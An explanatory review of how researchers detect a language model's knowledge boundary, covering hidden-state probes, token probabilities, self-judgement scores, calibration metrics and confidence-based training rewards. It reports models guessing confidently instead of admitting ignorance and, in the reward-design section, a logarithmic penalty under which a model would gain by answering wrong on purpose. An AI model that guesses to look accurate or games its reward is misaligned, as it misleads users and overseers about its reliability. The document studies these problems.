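# Detecting a language model's knowledge boundary during inference: signals, probes and their reliability

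## What a knowledge boundary is and how a detector is scored

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to continue text. It answers questions equally fluently whether or not it picked up the relevant facts in training. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples from Google's PaLM 2-S. For "Who founded Science of Mind?", the model gave the correct answer, "Ernest Holmes", under all ten prompts. For "Where is Benedict located?", it answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas on different attempts, but Benedict is in Hubbard County, Minnesota. Someone who asked each question only once would get a short, definite answer both times.

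A model's knowledge boundary is the line between the questions it can answer correctly from what it learned in training and the questions it cannot. A detector is any method that estimates, while the model is running, where a question falls relative to that line. It scores the question, the answer or part of the answer by how likely the model is to be wrong.

A model may guess even when told to answer only if it knows. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. The researchers blame the way developers grade models. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model tuned to do well on them does better by guessing.

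Some current models are far more likely than others to refuse or answer partially instead of giving a wrong answer. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual recall launched in October 2026, the most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, gets 68% of the questions right. The benchmark also measures what share of the responses that were not correct were wrong answers rather than partial answers or refusals. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%. The next two models are at 11% and 14%, and every other model on the list is at 14% or above. A model that refused every question would score 0%, so a low rate does not prove good detection.

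### Tokens, logits, hidden states and probes

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it computes one raw score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how random the choice of each token is. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the token with the highest logit approaches one. Always picking that token is called greedy decoding. At higher temperatures, the program draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same question can give different answers on different runs. In both cases, the program adds the new token to the text and runs the computation again.

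A language model passes its input through a series of layers to produce the logits. Llama 3 8B, a small open model that appears in many of these studies, has 32 layers. Each layer computes a vector for each token, called the hidden state (4,096 numbers in Llama 3 8B), which can depend on all the tokens before it. The hidden state at the last token of a question can therefore reflect the whole question. The final layer's hidden state at that position determines the logits for the first token of the answer.

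A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state and returns a probability, for example that the model will answer correctly. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, use the commonest kind, logistic regression:

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x} + b)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the hidden state, $\mathbf{w}$ is a list of weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. Researchers fit $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ on questions whose outcomes they have already checked, without changing the language model. Together, $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ define a flat surface that divides the space of hidden states in two. An and colleagues use a question's distance from this surface, $|\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x} + b| / \lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert$, as a measure of confidence.

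### Three boundaries and four kinds of failure

Speaking of a single knowledge boundary is a simplification. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), defines three, one inside another. For a piece of knowledge $k$, let $Q_k$ be the set of all question-and-answer pairs that express it. The outermost, universal boundary contains everything humans know and can express in such pairs. Inside it, the parametric boundary contains the knowledge a given model holds in its weights, meaning that at least one phrasing in $Q_k$ would draw out the right answer. The innermost, outward boundary contains the knowledge that testing confirms, meaning that the model answers correctly on every phrasing in $\hat{Q}_k$, the limited subset of $Q_k$ that has been tested.

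With $P_\theta(a|q)$ for the probability that the model gives answer $a$ to question $q$, and a threshold $\varepsilon$, these boundaries yield four types of knowledge:

| Type | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-agnostic known | $P_\theta(a \mid q) > \varepsilon$ for all pairs in $\hat{Q}_k$ | Right on every phrasing tried |
| Prompt-sensitive known | $P_\theta(a \mid q) > \varepsilon$ for some pair in $Q_k$, but $< \varepsilon$ for some pair in $\hat{Q}_k$ | Some phrasing works, and some phrasing tried does not |
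| Model-specific unknown | $P_\theta(a \mid q) < \varepsilon$ for all pairs in $Q_k$ | No phrasing works, though people know the answer |
| Model-agnostic unknown | $Q_k$ is empty | Nobody knows the answer |

Any conclusion that a model lacks a fact is provisional, because nobody can try every phrasing of the question, and an untried one might have elicited the correct answer.

In practice, work on detection often merges four cases that the taxonomy helps to pull apart.

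The simplest kind of knowledge boundary is a fact the model never learned. Birthdays are typical, because a model can't work them out from patterns in the data. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the error rate for such facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. More text, a larger model or a search engine may help, but rewording the question will not.

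A model may also fail to recall a fact it has learned. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is by testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the missing name and let it complete the sentence, or asked the question right after that passage. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage, two in the original direction and two reversed (where did Oasis play their first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them when they answered directly, and 11–12% when they could write out intermediate reasoning first. Recall failures were most common for rare facts. For Gemini 3 Pro, storage fell only from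 99.5% on the most visited pages to 94.5% on the least visited, while recall of the stored facts fell from 84.6% to 63.3%.

That gap is partly due to the definitions. A fact counts as stored if the model succeeds once with the passage in view, but it counts as recalled only if the model answers all four questions correctly, so a model that succeeds in one direction but not the other fails. The facts also come from Wikipedia, which most developers train on heavily. But Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) reached a compatible result with a different method in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*. They took questions that three small open models answered correctly on all six attempts, then changed the wording around the question. Between 4% and 24% of the answers became wrong, some of them even when the new wording only asked for factual and precise answers. Adding an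 instruction to be factual despite any problems in the text corrected 9% to 51% of these errors, depending on the model and set-up, but only 3.2% at most where the model had never produced the right answer.

Unanswerable questions have no correct answer as posed, for any model. *Don't Just Say "I don't know"!* (2024) lists questions about the future (which stock will do best in 2030), incomplete questions ("I went to the park last weekend. Did Tom go with me?") and incorrect questions. Asking what year Einstein won his second Nobel Prize would be an incorrect question. A model may have learned all the relevant facts, including that Einstein won only one, and still output a year. Li and colleagues' type for what nobody knows covers the stock question but doesn't fit the Einstein question well, because people know what is wrong with it.

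Ambiguous questions have more than one correct answer. "Who won the World Cup in 2023?" can be correctly answered with Spain (women's football), South Africa (men's rugby) or Australia (men's cricket). A model that knows all three results may spread its answers over the three countries, which looks much like ignorance to an outside observer. *Don't Just Say "I don't know"!* puts such questions in a separate category. Li and colleagues classify ambiguity inconsistently, in one place as knowledge that no model has and in another as uncertainty in the data, which they locate in the gap between what a model knows and what testing confirms. The second reading seems better, because clarifying the question would solve the problem without changing the model.

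The distinction matters because each case needs a different response once the detector flags it. Search helps when the model lacks a fact, and more reasoning or a new phrasing helps when it recalls the fact badly. If the question contains a false premise, the model can correct it, and if the question is ambiguous, the model can ask the user to clarify. A detector that returns only one number does not show which case applies.

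### How researchers decide that a model knows

To build or test a detector, researchers need questions with labels, and nobody can look up what a model knows. They ask it repeatedly and count. The procedure that later work borrows most often comes from Gekhman and colleagues, who named it SliCK. They put each question to the model under ten different prompts, each with four randomly chosen worked examples in front. Every prompt gave one greedy answer and 16 answers sampled at temperature 0.5, so that each question cost 170 answers. Four categories follow:

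- HighlyKnown: the greedy answer is right under all ten prompts.
- MaybeKnown: the greedy answer is right under some of them.
- WeaklyKnown: the greedy answer is never right, but a sampled one sometimes is.
- Unknown: no answer is ever right.

The questions were 24% HighlyKnown, 23% MaybeKnown, 17% WeaklyKnown and 36% Unknown. The share the model "knows" depends on the criterion, and the data don't show which criterion is correct. The model knows 24% of the questions if its greedy answer must always be right, 47% if that answer must be right at least once, and 64% if any right answer counts.

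Gekhman and colleagues count all 64% as known, reasoning that a model must have some association with a fact it sometimes gets right. But a model could also get it right by chance. When asked what kind of work Scott McGrew does, their model gave greedy answers that included "film director" and "actor", and sampled answers that included "musician" and the correct answer, "journalist". A model that had learned nothing about McGrew would also sometimes guess "journalist". If a blind guess has a one in a hundred chance of being right and the attempts are independent, 170 attempts produce at least one correct answer 82% of the time, which is enough for this rule to count the fact as known. The Unknown label is more reliable, since the model still got at most 3.2% of the Unknown questions right after further training on other questions. That figure rose with fewer than ten prompts, so using fewer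 prompts causes some known facts to be labeled unknown.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) still uses the four categories, but the rules vary considerably between studies. *BARREL* (2025) counts a question as known if a single sampled answer is right. Calderon and colleagues take eight samples per question and require more than half to be right. *When to Trust Context* (2025) draws 32 samples and sets the threshold for "highly known" at 85% and the threshold between "maybe" and "weakly" known at 30%. In one of its examples, the model answered "St. Louis" in 28 of 32 trials (87.5%), so the question counts as highly known. Simhi and colleagues require one greedy answer and five sampled ones to all be right. If the greedy answer is right, a fact with an 87.5% success rate passes that test only about half the time. When it fails, they exclude it from their data,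 because they keep only the two ends of the spectrum.

Labelling a question only "unknown" also discards the information in the wrong answers. *Decoding Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2025) splits unknown questions by how often the wrong answers repeat. If five samples name Mars, Venus, Jupiter, Saturn and Neptune, the question scores one fifth and counts as "unconfident unknown". Five identical wrong answers make it "confident unknown". These confident errors are the hardest cases for any detector that relies on the model's uncertainty.

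Many studies of abstention label each question from a single answer instead of repeated ones. An and colleagues argue that this mislabels many questions near the knowledge boundary, because a lucky guess counts as knowledge and a badly formatted right answer counts as ignorance. When they plotted the hidden states of known and unknown questions, the two groups overlapped heavily near the probe's decision surface and separated further from it. They then trained a model to say "I don't know" using only the quarter of the questions furthest from the surface. On a standard trivia set, Llama 3 8B scored 77.1 on a scale that combines right answers with proper abstentions, against 74.4 for ordinary training on single-answer labels. The gain fits their account of noisy labels, but it is under three points, and some of the overlap may reflect partial knowledge that relabelling would not remove.

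### When a detector reads, and what it can see

A live detector has to score whatever question the user has just asked. *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models* (Wang and Lu, 2026) addresses a different task, mapping the boundary offline with a program that repeatedly generates questions and tracks the model's uncertainty. A live detector can read its signal at three moments.

A detector can run after the model has processed the question but before it writes any of the answer. An and colleagues do this by reading the hidden state at the question's last token. Detection at this point takes little compute and comes early enough to send the question to a search engine instead. But because no answer exists yet, the detector can only judge whether the model is likely to get such a question right.

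A detector can monitor each token as the model produces it. This suits long answers, where a paragraph may contain one false date but otherwise be correct, and it lets a system stop before the false part reaches the user.

Once the model has answered, a detector can use the full text of the question and answer. An and colleagues feed both back into the model and read the hidden state at the answer's last token. Other methods prompt the model to judge its own answer, or sample several more answers and compare them, which multiplies the computation required.

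The signals a detector can use also depend on access to the model. Any user can read the model's text output. Some commercial services also return token probabilities, but others do not. *When to Trust Context* gives Anthropic's Claude models as an example without them, and uses agreement among repeated answers instead. Only someone who runs the model, in practice its developer or a user of an open-weight model, can read its hidden states.

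| Access | Before the answer | During the answer | After the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Ask whether the model can answer | Check each finished sentence against fresh samples | Ask for a confidence figure, or compare several answers |
| Token probabilities | Spread of probability over the first answer token | Probability of each new token | Average or lowest probability across the answer |
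| Hidden states | Probe at the question's last token | Probe at each answer token | Probe at the answer's last token |

### Scoring a detector: AUROC and calibration

Most studies report a detector's quality as an AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve comes from sliding an alarm threshold across all possible values and plotting the share of wrong answers caught against the share of right answers falsely flagged. The area under it has a simpler meaning: it is the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. With confidence $c$ in place of risk, $n_R$ right answers and $n_W$ wrong ones, one counts the pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, and ties count half:

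$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_R\, n_W}\sum_{i \in R}\sum_{j \in W}\left(\mathbb{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[c_i = c_j]\right)$$

Suppose a model gives five answers. Three are right, with confidence 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two are wrong, with confidence 0.7 and 0.3. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives six pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in every pair except 0.6 and 0.7. The AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, which here is 5/6, or about 0.83.

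A detector is well calibrated if answers given 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level. To measure calibration, researchers usually sort many answers into bands of similar confidence, compare the average confidence in each band with the share of right answers, and average the gaps. Five answers are too few to sort into bands, but all five together can illustrate the comparison. Their average confidence is 0.66 and 60% of them are right, a gap of 0.06.

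If every confidence is halved, the right answers have 0.45, 0.40 and 0.30, and the wrong ones 0.35 and 0.15. The order doesn't change, so five of the six pairs are still ranked correctly and the AUROC is still 0.83. But the average confidence falls to 0.33 against an accuracy of 0.60, so the gap grows from 0.06 to 0.27. Conversely, a detector that assigns 0.6 to all five answers matches the accuracy exactly, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it ranks no answer above another. Poor calibration is often easier to fix than poor ranking, because a developer with some labelled answers can rescale the scores, but no rescaling that keeps their order will improve the ranking. AUROC also doesn't account for how common wrong answers are or show what threshold to use, and both matter when a score has to trigger an action.

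Both measures depend on how the questions were labeled. Suppose that, in the five-answer example, the correct answer at 0.6 was a lucky guess. A stricter study that uses repeated sampling would detect this and label the question unknown. The known questions would then have scores of 0.9 and 0.8, the unknown ones 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and all six pairs would be in the right order. The AUROC would rise from 0.83 to 1.0 without any change in the detector. A study that instead drops the doubtful answers at 0.7 and 0.6 would also get 1.0, but on an easier test. Two published AUROCs are comparable only if the studies separated known from unknown in the same way and kept the same questions.

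## The case for the model's own probabilities and stated confidence

A language model computes a probability for every token it might write, so a detector that uses those probabilities to estimate the model's uncertainty needs no training and almost no extra computation. People who favour this approach argue that learning to predict text already makes the probabilities reflect uncertainty, and that developers can train a model to report its uncertainty better if it does so badly.

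The first half of the argument is that pretraining pushes a model's probabilities towards calibration. The model predicts each next token and incurs a loss of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If a sentence continues one way 30% of the time and another way 70% of the time, the average loss is lowest when the model gives those continuations probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, extend this to whole texts. Take every text to which the model gives more than some threshold probability, multiply those probabilities by a common factor, and rescale all the probabilities to sum to one. If this lowers the loss, training has stopped too early, because a large network could learn such a simple adjustment. A fully trained model should therefore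 give its high-probability texts a total probability that roughly matches how often they occur in the training distribution. This is a weak form of calibration because it concerns one threshold, not every level of confidence.

They also prove a result that bears on detection. Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible errors. Use the model as a detector by calling a statement valid if its probability is above $1/|E|$, and test it on a mixture that is half valid statements from the training distribution and half errors picked uniformly at random. With $\text{err}$ for the share of errors in the model's own output, $\text{err}_{\text{det}}$ for the share of the test it misclassifies and $\delta$ for the calibration gap,

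$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{det}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Kalai and colleagues use this to show why pretrained models make errors, but it also means that a model's error rate limits how often its probabilities misclassify statements. If a well-calibrated model makes errors 20% of the time, and there are far more possible errors than valid statements, then its probabilities misclassify at most about 10% of the test. Live detection is harder than this test because the model itself produced the errors to be detected, and those tend to have high probability.

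### From token probabilities to a score for an answer

Most answers have several tokens. The probability of a whole answer $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ to a question $q$ is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log P(a \mid q) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(a_t \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

This sequence log-probability penalises length. Three tokens with probability 0.9 each give 0.73, and thirty such tokens give 0.04, although the model was equally sure at every step. Length normalisation corrects for this by dividing the sum by $n$. Perplexity expresses the same average in another form:

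$$\text{PPL}(a \mid q) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(a_t \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a probability of 1, and higher values mean more uncertainty. The three-token answer and the thirty-token answer both have a perplexity of 1/0.9, or 1.11. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, averaged over tokens because harder programming problems need longer answers, so a sum would partly measure length. The average partly separated right answers from wrong ones on both trivia and code.

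Averaging token probabilities can hide a single uncertain token, even when that token carries the key fact. A 20-token sentence has a perplexity of 1.17 if 19 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the token that carries the date has 0.05. If all 20 tokens have a probability of 0.85, the perplexity is 1.18, so perplexity ranks the sentence with the nearly guessed date as very slightly safer. A detector that uses the lowest token probability would easily tell the two sentences apart (0.05 against 0.85), but it would also flag any point where the model merely had many good ways to continue the sentence.

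All of these scores mix uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about the phrasing. As Kadavath and colleagues point out, "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer. Suppose a model gives Washington a total probability of 0.95, split across three wordings at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.20. On a question about an obscure official, it might give 0.40 to one name and spread the rest over other people. The top answer to each question would score 0.40, though the model knows only the first fact.

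This effect can be large in programming, because many different programs can solve the same problem. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 200 answers per question and averaged $-\log P(a \mid q)$ over them, expecting high values where the model didn't know the answer. On code, this measure got worse at separating solved from unsolved problems as the models grew, because the larger models were solving harder problems, often with many different correct programs.

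### Asking the model to judge its own answer

The phrasing problem disappears if the answer is a single token. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) tested T5, BART and GPT-2 on question answering and found their probabilities poorly calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, so the model only had to divide its probability among "(A)", "(B)" and so on. The largest model was well calibrated on a wide range of tasks, including TruthfulQA, which is designed to elicit common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. It was worse when the model had to write out the chosen option in full, so at least part of the improvement over the 2020 results came from the format.

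A model could choose well among options just by comparing them, without knowing whether any of them is right. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy and calibration fell sharply. Even the largest model chose the new option too rarely, and 20 worked examples didn't help.

They then had the model judge one answer at a time, a method they called P(True). The model first answers the question in its own words. A second prompt repeats the question, shows the proposed answer and asks whether it is (A) True or (B) False. This judgement is one token long, however the model worded its answer, and the detector uses the probability of "(A)" as the score.

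Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct, on trivia, arithmetic, school maths problems, missing words in passages and Python programs. For the largest models, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than answers overall, and this gap grew with model size. But without worked examples in the prompt, most scores were near 0.5 and badly calibrated. Adding twenty examples mostly fixed the calibration. It did less to improve how well the scores ranked right answers above wrong ones, which was already fairly good.

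Models were worse at judging their own answers than other models' answers, and models of every size were better at classifying answers from smaller models. One likely reason is that a model's own mistakes are necessarily answers it rates as plausible. Showing a model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them helped considerably on short answers, but less on code and maths solutions. For example, if "Thomas Jefferson" appears twice among the five answers, the model has some evidence against "James Monroe" that it lacks when shown only Monroe.

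### Predicting success before answering

A model can estimate P(True) only once it has an answer to judge. Kadavath and colleagues also trained a model to estimate, before it wrote anything, the probability that it would answer a question correctly. They called this P(IK), short for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each question at temperature 1. If 20 were right, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They then added a small output layer that returns one number at the question's last token, and fine-tuned the whole model along with it, whereas a probe leaves the model unchanged.

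They trained one version on trivia only and another on four kinds of task, and then tested both on all four and on school maths problems, which neither had seen. These are the AUROCs for the largest model:

| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on all tasks except school maths |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Missing word in a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
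| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School maths problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The trivia-only version was well above chance on arithmetic but only modestly above it on the other three new tasks. Its calibration transferred worse than its ranking. Kadavath and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better, and a constant guess of 0.5 scores 0.25. On arithmetic, the trivia-only version scored 0.194 and the version trained on arithmetic scored 0.042, although both ranked the questions well. On missing words, the trivia-only version scored 0.431, much worse than the constant guess, because it gave almost every question a low probability.

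P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt, although it had not been trained to do so. For the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. Partial hints raised the score on maths problems, and hints that led to a wrong answer raised it less than good ones. This suggests that the estimate depends on whether the model can find an answer, not just on how obscure the question looks.

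But a question's general difficulty explains much of the P(IK) score. Kadavath and colleagues trained two models of the same size on different text and looked at the trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A gave an average P(IK) of 0.463 to the questions only it could answer and 0.408 to those only model B could answer. Model B averaged 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on model A's. Each model therefore scored the questions it could answer higher, but only by six or seven points. They also trained each model to predict the other's successes. Model A predicted its own successes no better than model B did (AUROC 0.863 for both), while model B predicted its own slightly better than model A did (0.872 against 0.846).

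### Confidence in words, and how training distorts it

A user without access to token probabilities can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. The model generates a reply such as "90%" token by token, like any other text, and no mechanism ties that figure to the probabilities it computed for its answer. Pretraining gives it examples of how people express confidence in their own knowledge, but these contain little information about how often the model is right. Kadavath and colleagues tried training a model to state its P(IK) as a percentage, saw no major gains in early experiments, and used the numerical output instead.

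Later stages of training make calibration worse. Developers usually follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, which has the model produce responses, scores them, and makes high-scoring responses more likely. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained this way on human preferences looked badly overconfident on multiple-choice questions. Raising the temperature to 2.5 when computing the probabilities largely corrected the overconfidence on three test sets. With two options, that temperature turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.86 and one of 0.90 into 0.71. In that case, training had exaggerated the model's confidence without destroying the information in it. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that changing the temperature could not fix.

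The usual reward for training reasoning models gives some support to that warning. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, whatever confidence the model expressed. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), by Damani and colleagues at MIT, reports that such training often damages calibration and raises the rate of wrong answers because it doesn't penalise guessing.

The benchmarks by which developers choose methods and models reward guessing too. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential ones and found only one that gives any credit for admitting uncertainty, and only a little. Their remedy is to penalise errors and tell the model the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and an error costs $L$, a model with probability $p$ of being right should answer when

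$$p - L(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

A penalty of 1 makes it worth answering above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%.

A comparison of two OpenAI models shows how much the scoring rule matters. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the other 63.2%, so o4-mini is better by accuracy alone. When Kalai and colleagues added an instruction saying that errors carried no penalty and the model should always make its best guess, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5% of the questions and got 21.8% right, slightly ahead of o4-mini.

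These figures also show that GPT-5-mini mostly declined questions it would have gotten wrong. It was right on 43% of the questions it chose to answer. When told to guess, it answered about another 62% of the test, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 points. If its other answers stayed the same, it was right on about 9% of the questions it had previously declined. Its refusals were therefore informative about what it knew, though more than half of the answers it volunteered were wrong.

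Judging models by accuracy alone also discourages fixes. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the same model judged the two answers inconsistent. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but right answers fell from 71% to 61%. Accuracy fell for the other three models too, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change.

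A calibrated model can still be useless. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that answers every question wrongly and states 0% confidence each time, which makes it perfectly calibrated. They also argue that a model that avoids hallucination should be poorly calibrated in the pretraining sense, because it has to answer "I don't know" when asked for a birthday, even where the statistics of its training text would favour some date. Users of such a model need its stated confidence to match its accuracy, and pretraining alone does not provide that.

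### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can train for this directly. An early method, calibration tuning (Kapoor et al., 2024), trains a model on graded answers to estimate how likely an existing answer is to be right. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand et al., 2026) notes that this work did not measure whether such training changes a model's ability to solve problems.

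*Beyond Binary Rewards* changes the reinforcement learning reward instead. The model reasons, gives an answer and states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $c = 1$ for a right answer and $c = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The first term rewards a right answer, and the second is a Brier penalty for misjudging whether the answer is right. A right answer with full confidence scores 1, a wrong answer with full confidence scores −1, and a wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0.

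Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being right. If it states 0.3, it earns $1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$ when right and $-0.3^2 = -0.09$ when wrong, which averages 0.09. If it states 0.9, it earns 0.99 when right and −0.81 when wrong, which averages −0.27. The ordinary reward would average 0.3 in both cases. For any chance $p$ of being right, the average works out as

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p\left(1-(1-q)^2\right) - (1-p)\,q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

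The second term is smallest when $q = p$, so stating the true probability always gives the highest average reward. The first term grows with $p$, so the model still gains by finding a better answer. One limit of the method is that small misstatements barely reduce the reward. Stating 0.4 instead of 0.3 lowers it by only 0.01 on average, so the model has less incentive to correct its stated probability as it gets closer to the true one.

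A logarithmic penalty also favours the true probability, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why it would be a bad choice here. The penalty is unbounded, so a model can get a higher reward by giving a deliberately wrong answer with almost no confidence. If the model has a 30% chance of being right and states that confidence correctly, its average reward under a logarithmic penalty is −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence gets 0. The deliberately wrong answer gets the higher reward whenever the model's chance of being right is below about 65%. This never happens under the Brier penalty, because a model that correctly states its chance $p$ of being right gets an average reward of $p^2$, which is never below zero.

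*Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that this reward substantially improved calibration with little loss of accuracy, both on the kinds of task used in training and on others. It also did better than separate classifiers trained to score finished answers. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning as well as the figure it gives at the end. Because the reward depends on $c$, both methods need questions with checkable answers, so they suit maths and trivia better than advice or long explanations.

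### Training a model to decide whether to try

Yang and colleagues trained models to write a short rationale before answering, then choose either to solve the problem or to delegate it to a stronger model. To create the labels, they had the original model attempt each problem five times. A maths problem counted as solvable if at least one attempt was right, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were. They tested six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

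The same model solves the problems and assesses itself, so training it for one task can ruin its performance on the other. When Yang and colleagues trained models to output only the label, the models kept an average of 34% of their original performance in maths and 20% in science. With reinforcement learning, which gave a reward of 1 if the decision matched the label and −1 if not, their performance averaged about 101% and 102% of the original. A model that has lost much of its ability can still look well trained, because it reproduces labels that describe what it could solve before training. Yang and colleagues avoided this by testing each model again after training and scoring its decisions against the new results.

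They scored the decisions with macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each of the two choices and averages the results, so a model can't score well by always making the more common choice. On maths, the 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 rose from 0.51 to 0.80. Supervised training on a stronger model's written rationales did well on a cruder measure, the total share of problems the model chose to solve. Qwen3 4B chose to solve 82.4% and could solve 81.8%. But it often picked the wrong ones, and only 79.0% of its decisions were right, fewer than if it had attempted every problem. The version trained with reinforcement learning made 87.8% of its decisions correctly. On science, however, reinforcement learning gave the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 a macro-F1 of 0.57, compared with 0.61 for training on the model's own rationales.

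Untrained signals did almost as well as the trained decision on the same maths problems, which supports the claim that uncertainty is already present in the output. The lowest token probability in a single answer scored 0.76 and agreement among five answers scored 0.78, compared with 0.80 for the trained decision. The trained decision, however, came before the model had attempted a solution and took about 151 tokens.

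Yang and colleagues also tested whether the decisions reflect a model's own ability or only general difficulty, a question the P(IK) work had left mostly open. They measured how often each Qwen model and an unrelated model, OLMoE, solved 722 programming problems. The decisions correlated with the model's own success rate at 0.22 to 0.32 when OLMoE's rate was held constant, but with OLMoE's rate at only 0.04 to 0.09 when the model's own rate was held constant. These correlations are modest, but they suggest that the decisions partly reflect each model's own ability. The Qwen models had received no self-assessment training on code, so some of the skill carried over from maths and science.

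These results are weaker evidence about factual recall, because the problems mostly test reasoning. Also, a maths problem that the model solves one time in five has a 67% chance of counting as solvable, so "solve" doesn't mean that a single attempt will probably succeed.

### How often frontier models guess

Kalai and colleagues tested four models on SimpleQA in February 2026. The models differed more in how often they abstained than in how often they were wrong. The shares below are calculated by subtraction from the published scores, so rounding could shift each by a point or two.

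| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, as a share of all responses that were not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 86% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 48% |

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy and the fewest wrong answers, but it almost always guessed on questions it couldn't answer. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest accuracy and declined about half of the questions it couldn't answer.

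All four models scored higher under a penalty of 1 per wrong answer when the prompt said that abstaining would earn half a point, which creates the same incentive as the penalty. GPT-5 went from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4 from 0.02 to 0.22. So the models had some usable estimate of their own reliability that they did not act on by default. The estimate was not good enough for penalties of 3 and 9, where all four had negative scores and would have done better by abstaining every time. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, although the prompt had set 75% as the bar.

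More accurate models did not necessarily guess less. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions on Artificial Analysis' AA-Omniscience benchmark correctly, the highest accuracy of any model at the time. According to the website Live in the Future, it gave a wrong answer in nearly nine out of ten of the remaining cases, or a little under 39% of all questions. The lowest rates of wrong answers on the October version are far lower, down to 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The questions changed between versions, so the figures don't measure exactly how much the field improved, but they show that a frontier model doesn't have to guess often. This fits the argument of Kalai and colleagues that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

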